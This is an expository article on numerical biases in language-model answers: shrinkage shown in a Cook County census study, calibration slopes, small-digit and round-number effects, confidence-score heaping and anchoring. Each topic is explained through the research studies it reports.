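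Experiments suggest that fear can add to the error. Ives and Breslawski (2025), in *Perceived threat and demographic misperception*, surveyed Muslims in Indonesia, where about 10% of the population is Christian. Some participants read about a law on building houses of worship, and others also read that Christians had used this law to dismantle a mosque. The first group put the Christian share at 23.1% on average, already about 13 points too high, and the second put it at 27.5%. The mosque story also mentioned an area where Christians are the majority, which may have raised the estimates. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Outnumbered*, Rebecca Ponce de Leon, Jacqueline Rifkin and Richard Larrick also found that people overestimate the presence of groups that seem to threaten their values.

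By contrast, another YouGov survey, of 3,906 Americans in spring 2025, found that people who overestimated the transgender population were somewhat less likely to favor restrictive bathroom laws. YouGov had expected the opposite. This is only a correlation, and it was reversed among Democrats.

Researchers also dispute whether minorities attract more attention and so seem more numerous. In experiments reported in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* (Kardosh and Sklar, 2026), participants saw sets of faces and estimated how many were Black. When the true share was 45%, the average estimate was above 50%. A pull toward a typical minority share of 50% or less cannot produce that result. Participants also overestimated Black faces that made up 25% of a set more than White faces that made up 25%. *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals* (Gayet,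 Sahakian and colleagues, 2022) had already disputed the social interpretation of that comparison, pointing out that people overestimate rare items even when they are colored marbles. Kardosh and Sklar cite a later replication and accept that shrinkage probably contributes.

A pull toward a typical value can't move an estimate past that value. In *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?*, Landgren, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) try to explain a survey in which 67% of Americans supported a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, but the average estimate of this support was 37%. A pull toward 50% could explain an estimate of 55%, but not one of 37%. Adding shrinkage and mistaken expectations to their simulations of social networks explained the gap only if supporters of the policy also had unusually many ties to opponents. Biased media coverage could also explain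 the gap, but the evidence for this is mixed.

Researchers can apply the same reasoning to a language model. If it estimates that a social group is 5% of the population when the true share is 1%, they can ask it about neutral groups of the same size, such as owners of an unusual appliance. Similar overestimates would point to shrinkage, while a much larger overestimate for the social group would suggest an additional cause.

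### The Cook County census study

Shah and colleagues tested language models for shrinkage using the populations of small areas in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The Census Bureau divides the county into 1,332 tracts and the tracts into 4,002 block groups, with at least one in each tract. A tract's population is the sum of its block groups' populations, so a model's answers should add up the same way. The researchers could therefore check the answers for consistency without knowing the true populations.

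The first of the researchers' two studies covered 30 tracts, each with two to five block groups, for a total of 89 block groups. It tested nine settings, each a model at a particular level of reasoning effort. In each prompt, the researchers gave the model one area's type, census code, description, central point and land area, and asked for its population and median household income according to the American Community Survey. They told the model to give its best estimate and not to refuse. They asked about each area two or three times and averaged the answers.

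The second study covered 300 tracts with 964 block groups and three settings. Shah and colleagues asked models about population and housing units and compared the answers with the 2020 census. They wrote down their predictions and tests before querying any model.

For each tract, they added up the answers for its block groups and compared the sum with the model's answer for the whole tract:

coherence error = |sum of block-group answers − tract answer| / tract answer

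Some of this error is noise. To measure how much, the researchers adjusted each model's average answers until they added up exactly, put the variation between runs back in, and calculated the coherence error. They repeated this 1,000 times. The table shows the medians for the first study. The last two columns show how far the sum of the block-group answers was above or below the tract answer in tracts with two and five block groups, respectively.

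| Model and reasoning effort | Coherence error | Expected from noise | Error in tract population | Pull slope | Two block groups | Five block groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low | 12.0% | 4.9% | 15.0% | 0.59 | −1% | +33% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium | 12.6% | 4.7% | 19.1% | 0.64 | −8% | +57% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 13.4% | 4.4% | 14.7% | 0.62 | −2% | +20% |
| GPT-6 Luna, none | 16.2% | 5.0% | 19.5% | 0.16 | −18% | +35% |
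| GPT-6 Luna, low | 17.2% | 6.7% | 22.3% | 0.46 | −17% | +27% |
| GPT-5.4, none | 15.3% | 6.7% | 16.7% | 0.28 | −27% | +42% |
| GPT-4.1, none | 21.4% | 7.7% | 25.4% | 0.25 | −24% | +62% |
| Grok 4.7, low | 12.6% | 5.2% | 16.7% | 0.35 | −13% | +34% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, none | 18.4% | 3.4% | 23.1% | 0.21 | −13% | +65% |

In all nine settings, the coherence error was larger than noise could explain. For Grok 4.7 and for GPT-6.1 Sol at low effort, none of the 1,000 simulations reached the observed value. Raising GPT-6.1 Sol's reasoning effort from low to high made its answers more repeatable, reducing the median difference between two answers about the same tract from 12.0% to 8.5%, but its coherence error rose slightly.

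The second study confirmed the result. The median coherence error was between 16.0% and 28.6%, while noise alone would rarely have produced more than 6.0% to 11.2%, depending on the setting.

The models almost never recalled the published figures. In the second study, each setting gave about 890 answers for tract population and about 890 for tract housing units, and at most 3 in either set matched the census count. For block groups, at most 14 of roughly 2,880 answers matched. But all three settings gave the exact 2020 population of Cook County every time, a figure that presumably appears in far more documents than the population of any one block group.

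Shrinkage explains why a model's block group answers don't add up to its tract answer. Suppose a model has so little information about individual areas that it gives about 1,200 people for every block group and 3,600 for every tract. The answers agree for a tract with three block groups. With two block groups, the sum is 2,400, a third below the tract answer, and with five it is 6,000, two-thirds above. Real answers vary more than this, but most settings in the table show the same change from a shortfall to an excess. Only two tracts in the first study had five block groups, so the table's percentages for that group are rough. For the 49 tracts with six or seven block groups in the second study, the population sum exceeded the tract answer by 24% to 44%.

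The three block groups in one tract in the Chicago Lawn area have 884, 2,065 and 2,682 residents, according to the American Community Survey. GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates were 1,050, 1,057 and 1,247. The highest estimate was only about 19% above the lowest, although the actual populations differ threefold.

Shah and colleagues also fitted simple statistical formulas that estimate one area at a time. A formula that used only the typical size of a tract or block group had a coherence error of 27.3%. Adding land area and location reduced the error to 12.3%, about the same as the best language models. The formulas also gave sums that were too low with two block groups and too high with five, so this pattern can arise without a language model.

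The clearest evidence comes from 60 tracts in the second study that each consist of a single block group. The tract and the block group are the same area, so they have the same population, and the prompts differed only in the area's type, code and description. When the prompt called the area a block group rather than a tract, the median answer was 17% lower for GPT-6.1 Sol, 27% lower for GPT-6 Luna and 29% lower for GPT-5.4.

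The label apparently changes which typical value the model uses. Under the block-group label, the median answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna were 1,228 and 1,220, close to the median for all block groups in the county (1,218) but well below the median for these areas (1,526). Their answers under the tract label were about right. GPT-5.4's block-group answers, by contrast, were close to the census count, but its tract answers were typically more than 50% too high. The direction of the error for the same place can thus depend on the category the question mentions.

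These results come from one American county and questions about population and housing. In the first study, the researchers also asked for median incomes, which can't be summed across areas. They listed the ten poorest tracts twice, once from the tract answers and once from the block-group answers. For each of GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, the two lists differed by one tract, so shrinkage can change a ranking as well as a total.

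### Pull slope and calibration slope

In the Cook County study, the model's answers for a given true population were, on average, too close to the typical size. But in most settings, the true population for a given answer was, on average, even closer to the typical size than the answer was, so moving the answers further in that direction would have made them more accurate.

The pull slope answers the first question. It measures how much the answer rises when the true value rises. The calibration slope answers the second and measures how much the true value rises when the answer rises. A calibration slope of 1 means that large and small answers can be taken at face value on average, while a slope below 1 means that the answers are too spread out. Let r be the correlation between answers and true values, both as logarithms. Then

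pull slope = r × (standard deviation of answers / standard deviation of true values)

calibration slope = r × (standard deviation of true values / standard deviation of answers)

Multiplying the two slopes cancels the standard deviations and leaves r², so at least one slope must be below 1 unless the correlation is perfect. In the ideal case of the invented towns, the best weight was 0.5, which gives a pull slope of 0.5 and a calibration slope of 1. The answers are biased toward the middle for any given true rate, but towns for which the model answers 15% have an average rate of 15%.

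In the second Cook County study, GPT-6.1 Sol's population answers for block groups had a pull slope of 0.39 and a calibration slope of 0.56. Their product is 0.22, so the correlation was only about 0.47. Suppose that the typical block group has 1,200 residents and that the model is right about it on average. The two slopes then give very different results for a number five times as large:

- If an area has 6,000 residents, the expected answer is 5^0.39, or about 1.9, times the typical size. That is roughly 2,250, which is much too low.
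- If the model answers 6,000, the expected population is 5^0.56, or about 2.5, times the typical size. That is roughly 2,950, so the answer is about twice as high as it should be.

Block groups with 6,000 residents are rare, so when a model gives a number that large, the area is usually only moderately large and error has pushed the estimate too high. This happens even though the model underestimates areas that really are that large.

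Someone who has only the model's answer should therefore move it toward the typical value. For GPT-6.1 Sol, this means multiplying the answer's logarithmic distance from the typical value by 0.56, which turns 6,000 into about 2,950. The calibration slope then becomes 1, but the pull slope falls from 0.39 to 0.22. The corrected answers are more accurate overall but look more biased when compared with the true values.

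Correcting for the pull would badly distort the estimates. Raising the pull slope to 1 would require dividing each estimate's logarithmic distance from the typical value by 0.39, which would turn an estimate of 6,000 residents in a single block group into about 74,000.

Calibration slopes were below 1 in eight of the nine settings in the first study, and between 0.30 and 0.56 in the second. For Grok 4.7 in the first study, the slope was 0.80, and the margin of error included 1. All of these slopes come from averages of several runs. Single answers are noisier, which spreads them out further without making them follow the truth any better, so their slope should be lower still.

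### Better totals from the parts

A tract's population must equal the sum of its block groups' populations, so the researchers also used this rule to correct the answers. They replaced each tract answer with the average of the original answer and the sum of the block-group answers, then scaled the block-group answers to match the new total, a method statisticians call reconciliation. If a model puts a tract at 4,000 people and its block groups at a total of 5,000, reconciliation changes the tract's figure to 4,500 and lowers each block group's figure by 10%.

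In the first study, reconciliation lowered the median error for tracts in all nine settings, by 2.9 to 6.2 percentage points. It changed the error for block groups by no more than 3.4 points in either direction. The method works because the sum of the block-group estimates is a second estimate of the tract's total, and it reflects how many block groups the tract contains.

In the second study, using the sum of the block-group estimates as the tract's population, and leaving those estimates unchanged, was even simpler and about as effective. For GPT-6.1 Sol's population answers, this reduced the typical tract error from a factor of about 1.20 to 1.14. Asking about the tract 12 times and averaging the answers barely helped, because the pull toward the typical size was the same each time. Multiplying the number of block groups by the model's own county-wide average per block group gave larger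 errors than the sum did, so the sum contained useful information beyond the number of block groups. The researchers describe these comparisons as exploratory. A more elaborate correction that they had designed in advance did not reliably beat the simple methods.

Asking for a tract and all its block groups in one prompt also made the numbers add up, but the models did this by choosing a total and dividing it, often in proportion to land area. In the first study, this made the block-group figures less accurate in four of the five settings. Putting the model's own tract answer into each block-group question did not help either. GPT-5.4 divided the quoted total by about three, regardless of how many block groups the tract had.

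The coherence error can also help identify inaccurate estimates when no true figures are available. Across the nine settings, larger coherence errors generally accompanied larger tract errors, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Within a setting, the check was useful for some models. For Grok 4.7, a coherence error above 10% flagged nine of the ten tracts whose population estimates were more than 20% off, compared with six expected by chance.

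Estimates that add up can still be wrong, however. Multiplying each area's size by the county's average population density gives figures that add up exactly, but their median error for tracts is 62%. In the Chicago Lawn tract, GPT-6.1 Sol's block-group answers summed to 3,354, 4% more than its tract answer of 3,218, but the tract has 5,631 residents.

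## Small digits and round numbers

A model that is unsure of a figure spreads its probability over many possible numbers, but it has to write just one. Choosing one number can bias the answer even if the probabilities are reasonable. The probabilities can also reflect the training text, where small digits are more common than large ones and people often round numbers.

### How decoding can lower an answer

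Suppose a model can narrow the number of union members in a town only to between 100 and 999, and it spreads its probability evenly on a logarithmic scale. It then assigns about the same probability to 100–199, 200–399 and 400–799. The probability that the first digit is 1 is log₁₀(200/100), or about 30%, compared with about 5% for a first digit of 9. The median of this distribution is about 316, and the mean is about 390.

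Greedy decoding nevertheless gives 100. The most probable first digit is 1. After a 1, the most probable second digit is 0, with 14% against 13% for another 1. After 10, the most probable third digit is also 0. A model that has a single token for each three-digit number also outputs 100, because that is the most probable number, although its probability is only 0.4%.

If the real towns follow the model's predicted distribution, an answer of 100 is never too high and is on average about 290 members too low. Sampling at temperature 1 draws answers from that same distribution, so they are too high as often as they are too low, and 30% of them start with 1. Temperatures between 0 and 1 give results between these two. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them, a model that writes digit by digit starts about 55% of its answers with 1.

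Most beliefs have no hard limits like 100 and 999. A common choice for sizes and counts is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the number follows a bell curve. The number itself then has a long tail of large values. If the median is m and the natural logarithm has a standard deviation of s, then

mode (most probable value) = m × e^(−s²)

median = m

mean = m × e^(s²/2)

Suppose the median is 500 members and s is 0.7, so that about two-thirds of the probability lies between 250 and 1,000. The table shows the answer that each method gives. The last column gives the average signed error over many towns whose true sizes follow the same distribution.

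| Way of answering | What it returns | Answer | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single sample | A random value from the belief | Usually 250–1,000 | 0 |
| The average of many samples | The mean | 639 | 0 |
| The median of many samples | The median | 500 | −139 |
| The most frequent of a huge number of samples | The mode | 306 | −333 |
| Greedy decoding, digit by digit, with a comma in thousands | Neither mode, median nor mean | 1,000 | +361 |
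| Greedy decoding, digit by digit, without commas | Neither mode, median nor mean | 100 | −539 |

Greedy decoding would return the mode if the answer's length were fixed at three digits. Otherwise the most probable first digit is 1, at 22%, followed by 2, at 16%, because numbers in the 100s and in the 1,000s both start with 1. If the model uses commas, a comma is then more probable than any digit, and the answer becomes 1,000. If it doesn't, it writes 100 and stops, because stopping is slightly more probable than adding another zero. Greedy decoding therefore favors small digits, but they make the number too small only if it also has the right length.

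The best estimate depends on what the number is for. The mode has the best chance of being exactly right, and the median is equally likely to be too high or too low. Someone adding up the figures for many towns needs the mean, because the medians would give a total 22% too low.

### Benford's law and the small-digit preference

The belief in the first example follows Benford's law, which gives the probability that a number starts with the digit d as

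P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

The astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed in 1881 that the first pages of books of logarithms, which covered numbers starting with 1, were more worn than the rest. In 1938, the physicist Frank Benford confirmed the pattern in more than 20 datasets. Many economic records, scientific measurements and population statistics follow it, so a model's training data contains far more numbers that start with 1 than with 9.

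Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) tested whether this makes models write too many small digits in *Benford's Curse*. They counted digits in Olmo-Mix-1124, a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text, and found frequencies close to Benford's law. They then built a benchmark of seven kinds of arithmetic problem, including multiplication, linear equations, roots and the next term of a sequence, with more than 1,000 questions of each kind. According to the paper's NeurIPS 2025 abstract, the digits in the correct answers are evenly distributed within each kind. Any excess of small digits must therefore come from the model.

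All six open-weight models tested wrote too many small digits, especially 1. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of all digits instead of 10%, while 8 and 9 were much too rare.

The skew was stronger in the model's incorrect answers. For each one, Shao and colleagues recorded the first digit that differed from the correct answer. For example, if the correct answer is 5,824 and the model writes 5,124, that digit is 1. For Mistral-7B, these digits closely followed Benford's law. The researchers could do this only for models that write one digit per token, so they left out Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo.

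Under Benford's law, small digits are much more common than large ones only in the first position of a number. In the second position, 0 has a probability of 12.0% and 9 has 8.5%, and later positions are almost even. The first wrong digit in a model's answer can occur in any position. If many of these errors were in later positions, the models' bias toward small digits goes beyond Benford's law, because small digits are barely more common there in real-world numbers.

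How often a preference for small digits makes answers too low depends on the true numbers. Suppose a model gets only the leading digit wrong and picks the wrong digit in proportion to Benford's frequencies. If the true leading digits are spread evenly from 1 to 9, about 67% of the wrong answers are too low. If the true figures follow Benford's law, as many published statistics do, only about 46% are too low, because many of those figures start with 1 and a wrong leading digit can only raise them. The small-digit pattern could therefore be strong in an arithmetic test and still cause little overall bias in recalled statistics, where errors that raise figures starting with 1 would largely offset errors that lower figures starting with 8 or 9.

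### Where the preference arises in the model

Each layer of a language model revises an internal representation of the text. A technique called the logit lens converts the representation at any layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. Shao and colleagues applied it to uncertain answers and found that the digit 1 had little advantage in the middle layers but gained quickly in the final ones. When 1 and a larger digit were equally probable at some layer, 1 usually became the more probable of the two in later layers.

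In each layer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network processes each position separately. In the late layers, the model's digit preferences matched the output of the feed-forward networks much more closely than that of attention. Individual neurons in these networks favor particular digits. The total strength of these preferences for each digit across the whole model had a correlation of 0.95 with how often that digit occurs in the training text, though this is based on only ten digits.

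To test whether the neurons cause errors, the researchers switched off the 0.01% that most strongly favored the digit 1, and only while the model was writing a digit. They tested four models on four of the tasks, and the digit 1 became less common in all 16 combinations. On the root problems, it fell from 21.6% to 10.7% of the digits in Mistral-7B's answers. Some wrong answers also became correct. One model had solved 366k = 5,856 as k = 161, and after the change it gave the correct answer, 16.

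Accuracy barely changed, however. It rose in 11 of the 16 combinations, fell in four and stayed the same in one, with changes between −1.42 and +1.34 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-7B on the root problems, the intervention corrected 4.96% of all answers, but accuracy fell by 0.80 points, so it must have turned about 5.8% from right to wrong. Shao and colleagues take the corrected answers as evidence that the neurons cause some of the errors. But any disturbance will correct some answers and make others wrong, so the corrections alone are weak evidence. The drop in the frequency of 1 shows more clearly that these neurons affect which digits the model writes.

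The experiments do not establish where the preference for small digits comes from. Shao and colleagues do not claim that the training data causes it, because testing that would require training models on text with different digit frequencies. They also tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and only on arithmetic, so the results do not show that a large current model recalls published figures with too many small digits.

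### Errors in a single digit

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers, all with totals below 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. If the correct total was 833, the model was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last one.

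These answers are not round numbers, even though their errors are. For example, an answer of 633 is wrong by exactly 200 but is not a multiple of 5 or 10. Researchers looking for heaping on round numbers therefore have to count the answers, not the errors.

Levy and Geva asked the model which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in only one digit. It was wrong 6% of the time when the last digit differed, 3% when the tens digit differed and 8% when the hundreds digit differed. If it had compared the sizes of the numbers, a difference of several hundred should have been much easier to detect than a difference of a few units.

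To find out why, the researchers trained small programs called probes to read numbers from the model's internal representation. Some probes read each digit separately, as a position on a circle that runs from 0 to 9 and back to 0. Together, these probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time, while a probe for the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time.

Levy and Geva then moved one digit halfway around its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. The model's output changed exactly as intended in 10–15% of cases and came close in about half. A random replacement would match exactly 0.1% of the time. The digit representations therefore affect the answer, but the model may also store the number in other ways.

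A wrong digit can make a number too high or too low, so these errors can be large without necessarily causing a bias. An error in the hundreds digit is no less likely than one in the last digit, but it is a hundred times larger. These results are from 2024 and concern mental arithmetic by a small model. Levy and Geva found a similar pattern in GPT-4o, but only with sums of 20 numbers.

People make similar mistakes when they recall a number they have read. In *Encoding of Numerical Information in Memory*, Eriksson and Lindskog (2017) asked 540 American adults to read a story in which an alien collects baseball caps. The number of caps was one of nine three-digit numbers, each starting with a different digit from 1 to 9. About five minutes later, participants had to recall the number. Among those who got the hundreds digit wrong, 38% still had the tens digit right, compared with 11% expected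 by chance.

The wrong hundreds digits were mostly small. Nearly half were 0, meaning the person gave a number below 100, and 1 was the next most common. When the researchers replaced the caps with grains of sand in a second study, fewer people gave a number that was too small, and the number of people who gave an answer with more than three digits rose from 10 to 23. People who had forgotten the number apparently guessed a plausible number for the object. Small digits in wrong answers can therefore come from expectations about size as well as from a preference for the digits themselves, and the same could be true of a language model.

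### Numbers that occur inside other numbers

A model may also assign too much probability to numbers that form part of longer ones. Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues trained a small, 6.3-million-parameter model from scratch on nothing but numbers for their AAAI-26 paper, *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?* They wrote the numbers from zero to two million in English words and drew the training examples so that all numbers were equally likely, so they knew the correct probability of each number, which nobody knows for ordinary text.

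The model learned the even distribution almost perfectly, except that it gave too much probability to the numbers from "one" to "ten" and to the multiples of ten up to "one hundred". "One" was the most probable of them all, and "one hundred" was much more probable than the other multiples of ten. These are the words and phrases that occur most often inside longer numbers, as in "one hundred and fifty-four thousand". The same numbers were too probable when the researchers trained the model on an uneven distribution.

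A tiny error in the probability of stopping could be enough to cause this. About 1.1 million of the numbers up to two million start with the word "one", but only the number 1 ends there, so the correct probability of stopping after "one" is about 1 in 1.1 million. If a model puts it at 1 in 100,000, it answers "one" 11 times as often as it should.

If the same thing happens with numbers written in digits, a model would sometimes stop too early and give 14 instead of 14,665. This error would always make the number too small. But Ranga and colleagues tested only a very small model and numbers written as words. Real text also contains many clues about how long a number should be.

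### Why rounding to the nearest value adds little bias

Heaping on round numbers does not necessarily make answers too high or too low on average. Suppose a model rounds 100 percentages to the nearest multiple of 5 and makes no other errors. If the true values are spread evenly, the errors lie between −2.5 and +2.5 points and average zero. Their typical size is 5/√12, or about 1.4 points. The errors partly cancel in the sum of the 100 figures, so the total is typically off by about 14 points.

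If the model instead always rounds down to a multiple of 5, the errors lie between −5 and 0 and average −2.5 points, so the total of the 100 figures is 250 points too low.

Rounding to the nearest round number can also cause a bias if the true values are bunched together. When rounded to the nearest multiple of 5, unemployment rates of 3.8%, 4.1% and 4.4% all become 5%, with an average error of +0.9 points. Rates of 5.6%, 6.2% and 7.1% also become 5%, with an average error of −1.3 points. Over a wide range of rates these errors largely cancel, but someone who studies only countries with unemployment near 4% would find the answers too high.

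### Grades and confidence scores

The clearest evidence of heaping comes from questions that ask a model for a judgment. In *CBEVAL* (Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues, 2024), a model graded 1,000 student essays on a scale from 1 to 100. The grades clustered at multiples of 5, and the most common grade was 65. Because an essay has no true grade, this result shows heaping but can't show whether the grades were too high or too low.

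Researchers can check a model's confidence scores against how often its answers are correct. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and had them state their confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 to 100. Depending on the model, between 88.7% and 96.5% of the scores were multiples of 5, compared with 21% if all scores were equally likely. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible scores, and its three most common scores made up at least 78% of its replies.

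This heaping is present in the models' token probabilities and is not just a product of greedy decoding. Dai and Wang ran their main experiments at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 GPT-5.2 still gave multiples of 5 in 88.1% of its replies to the general-knowledge questions, down from 94.2%. They could examine the probabilities behind the scores in only two models. Among the five most probable tokens, multiples of 5 held 92.4% of the probability in LLaMA-4-Maverick and 94.1% in Qwen3-235B.

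Unusual scales weakened the heaping on round numbers but did not remove it. GPT-5.2 gave multiples of 5 in 76.8% of its replies on a scale from 0 to 73, and in 58.3% on a scale from 3 to 38. An even spread would give about 20% in both cases. Dai and Wang suggest that the heaping occurs because round numbers are more common in the training text. The token probabilities fit this explanation, but they also fit the possibility that the model learned from people how to report confidence.

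The scores were also too high. GPT-5.2's most common score was 95, but only 85% of the answers with that score were correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a score of 100 in 68.4% of its replies, and 79% of those answers were correct. For each of the six models, accuracy at its most common score was 10 to 29 percentage points below that score.

Rounding accounts for little of this gap. A model that rounds its confidence to the nearest multiple of 5 changes it by at most 2.5 points. Rounding to 100 is always upward, because confidence can't exceed 100. The rest of the gap is overconfidence, which would remain if the models reported scores like 93 and 97. So heaping and bias can occur in the same answers for different reasons.

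Heaping also loses information, because a model that reports 95 for almost every answer can't show which ones are less certain. In a further test, all seven models (the original six and Llama 3 8B) separated correct from incorrect answers somewhat better on a 0–20 scale than on a 0–100 scale.

### Avoiding round numbers

When asked for a random number, however, many models avoid round numbers. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability that open-weight models assign to each number when a prompt asks for a random integer, for example between 1 and 100. For each number, Ansari multiplied the probabilities of its tokens by the probability that the model then stops. Without the last step, the probability of 1 would include the probabilities of other numbers that start with 1, such as 17 and 100. This method calculates the probabilities directly, so the results contain no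 sampling noise.

The study compared 15 models before and after instruction tuning. The table shows the probability the models gave each group of numbers, divided by the probability the group would have if all numbers were equally likely. A value of 1 means no preference. The figures are medians over all usable tests, and both groups exclude the ends of the range.

| Range | Multiples of 10, before tuning | Multiples of 10, after tuning | Other multiples of 5, before tuning | Other multiples of 5, after tuning |
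|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 1.31 | 0.54 |
| 1–30 | 1.12 | 0.06 | 1.33 | 0.59 |
| 1–100 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 0.16 |

Before tuning, the models chose multiples of 10 about as often as other numbers. After tuning, they almost never chose multiples of 10, and they chose other multiples of 5 less often. The results for 1–100 are the most reliable, because the shorter ranges contain only one or two multiples of 10 apart from the endpoints. The tuned models also almost never chose the first or last number of the range.

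Tuning made all 15 models less random, but their most frequent answers differed. When asked for a number between 1 and 30, Gemma 3 4B spread its answers almost evenly before tuning and gave 17 with nearly 100% probability afterward. Qwen3-1.7B shifted from 17 to 15, which it gave almost every time. For numbers between 1 and 100, 42 was the most frequent answer in 13 of 33 tests, more than any other number.

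Decoding adds little to this concentration, but greedy decoding can make a nearly even distribution look concentrated. Before tuning, OLMo-2-7B spread its probability almost evenly over the numbers from 1 to 30. The most likely number, 19, had a probability of only 4.5%, yet greedy decoding would return it every time. When the top choices are nearly tied, small numerical differences can also change the greedy answer. Ansari ran the same models on two computers that store numbers in different formats, and the greedy results agreed in 117 of 125 cases but were completely different in some of the other eight.

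In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) asked six models for random numbers 75,600 times in seven languages. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, writes out its reasoning before it answers. In about 10% of cases, it proposed a central value in its reasoning, usually 50 or 67 for the range from 1 to 100, and immediately rejected it.

Models may treat round numbers differently in confidence scores and random numbers because they imitate different human habits. People usually state their confidence in round numbers, but a round number may not look random enough. Ansari considers it natural to suppose that tuning data carries human habits of choosing numbers, but could not test this because the developers have not published the data. Kubovy and Psotka's psychological theory, which Ansari compares with the results, also does not cover avoiding round numbers. The task may not be the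 only reason for the difference, because the two studies tested different models. Ansari's had at most 8 billion parameters, while most of Dai and Wang's were far larger.

### Are recalled statistics heaped?

No study found so far has measured heaping on round numbers in the statistics that models recall. The closest is *What can LLM tell us about cities?* (2024), which reports that a model often gave a generic placeholder value when it could not recall a figure. The model's repeated answers also varied much more for mining data, which it predicted poorly, than for COVID-19 data, which it predicted well. A placeholder can be any number, so these results do not show that the answers were round.

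Grades, confidence scores and random numbers are a poor guide to recall, because the model chooses them freely. If it remembers that the union membership rate is 9.9%, it has no reason to round. If it has forgotten the figure, it may write 10%, as people often do in conversation, and this habit would produce too many round numbers. It may instead write a more precise number like 11.3%, because published statistics usually have a decimal place, and then there would be too few. Rounding seems to play a small part in people's recall errors. When Eriksson and Lindskog reanalyzed an experiment in which 127 children recalled numbers from stories, only about 5% of the errors were consistent with rounding.

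Existing studies of recall could easily have missed heaping on round numbers. The Federal Reserve researchers averaged ten answers to each question, which hides round numbers. For example, answers of 10%, 10% and 15% average 11.7%. Someone could instead check for heaping by counting the round numbers among the individual *NaijaFacts* answers.

A model could also learn figures that people had already rounded. The United States had 14.665 million union members in 2025, which one article might describe as "more than 14 million" and another as "nearly 15 million". If a model reproduces only the number, without the words before it, the first figure is 4.5% too low and the second is 2.3% too high. Recalled figures would be biased if one kind of phrase were more common than the other, even if every article were correct.

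## Numbers already in the prompt

Psychologists had studied anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate, for decades before anyone tested language models for it.

### The wheel experiment and the anchoring index

In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with a wheel of fortune that stopped at either 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65 (recounted in *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo, 2025). The wheel gave no information about the United Nations, so the two groups should have given similar answers.

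Researchers usually measure the strength of the pull with the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel experiment, this gives (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and 1 means the answers differed as much as the anchors did. A negative index means the higher anchor produced lower answers.

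In an invented example, two groups of users ask a model for the union membership rate, which is 10%. The first group has just mentioned an order of 40 chairs, and the second an order of 5. The median answers are 14% and 7%, so the index is (14 − 7) / (40 − 5), or 0.2. The signed error is +4 points for the first group and −3 points for the second. If the groups are the same size, these errors nearly cancel, averaging +0.5 points.

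The index does not show what the model would have answered without an anchor. Suppose the pull works like shrinkage, with the anchor in place of the typical value, so that the answer is 80% of the model's own estimate plus 20% of the anchor. The model's own estimate must then be 7.5%. A mention of 20 chairs would raise the answer to 10%, the correct rate. An anchor can therefore make an answer more accurate by accident, if it pulls the answer in the opposite direction from an error the model would have made anyway.

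### How often models are affected

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write 100 test questions for *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, and people then checked and edited them. Sixty of the questions have two parts, a comparison and then an estimate, as in the wheel experiment. One example is whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. The other 40 begin with an irrelevant statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114", followed by a question about a quantity, such as the weight of a pelican.

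The researchers asked each question 100 times per condition. They counted a comparison question as affected if the answers after the high and low anchors differed significantly and the index was above 0.4. They counted a question with an irrelevant statement as affected if the answers with and without the statement differed significantly and by more than 20% on average. The table shows the share of affected questions for eight of the 11 models.

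| Model | Comparison questions | Irrelevant statements | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50.0% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.0% | 34.2% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

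Larger models were generally less affected, and the two reasoning models were affected least. The figures for the smallest model come almost entirely from the irrelevant statements, because most of its results on the comparison questions were unusable.

These shares are weak evidence of how often anchoring occurs in ordinary use. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose questions that models were unlikely to know, so the results apply to estimates, not recall. They also ignored the direction of each change, so an answer could count as affected if it moved away from the anchor or if an irrelevant statement had disturbed it in some other way.

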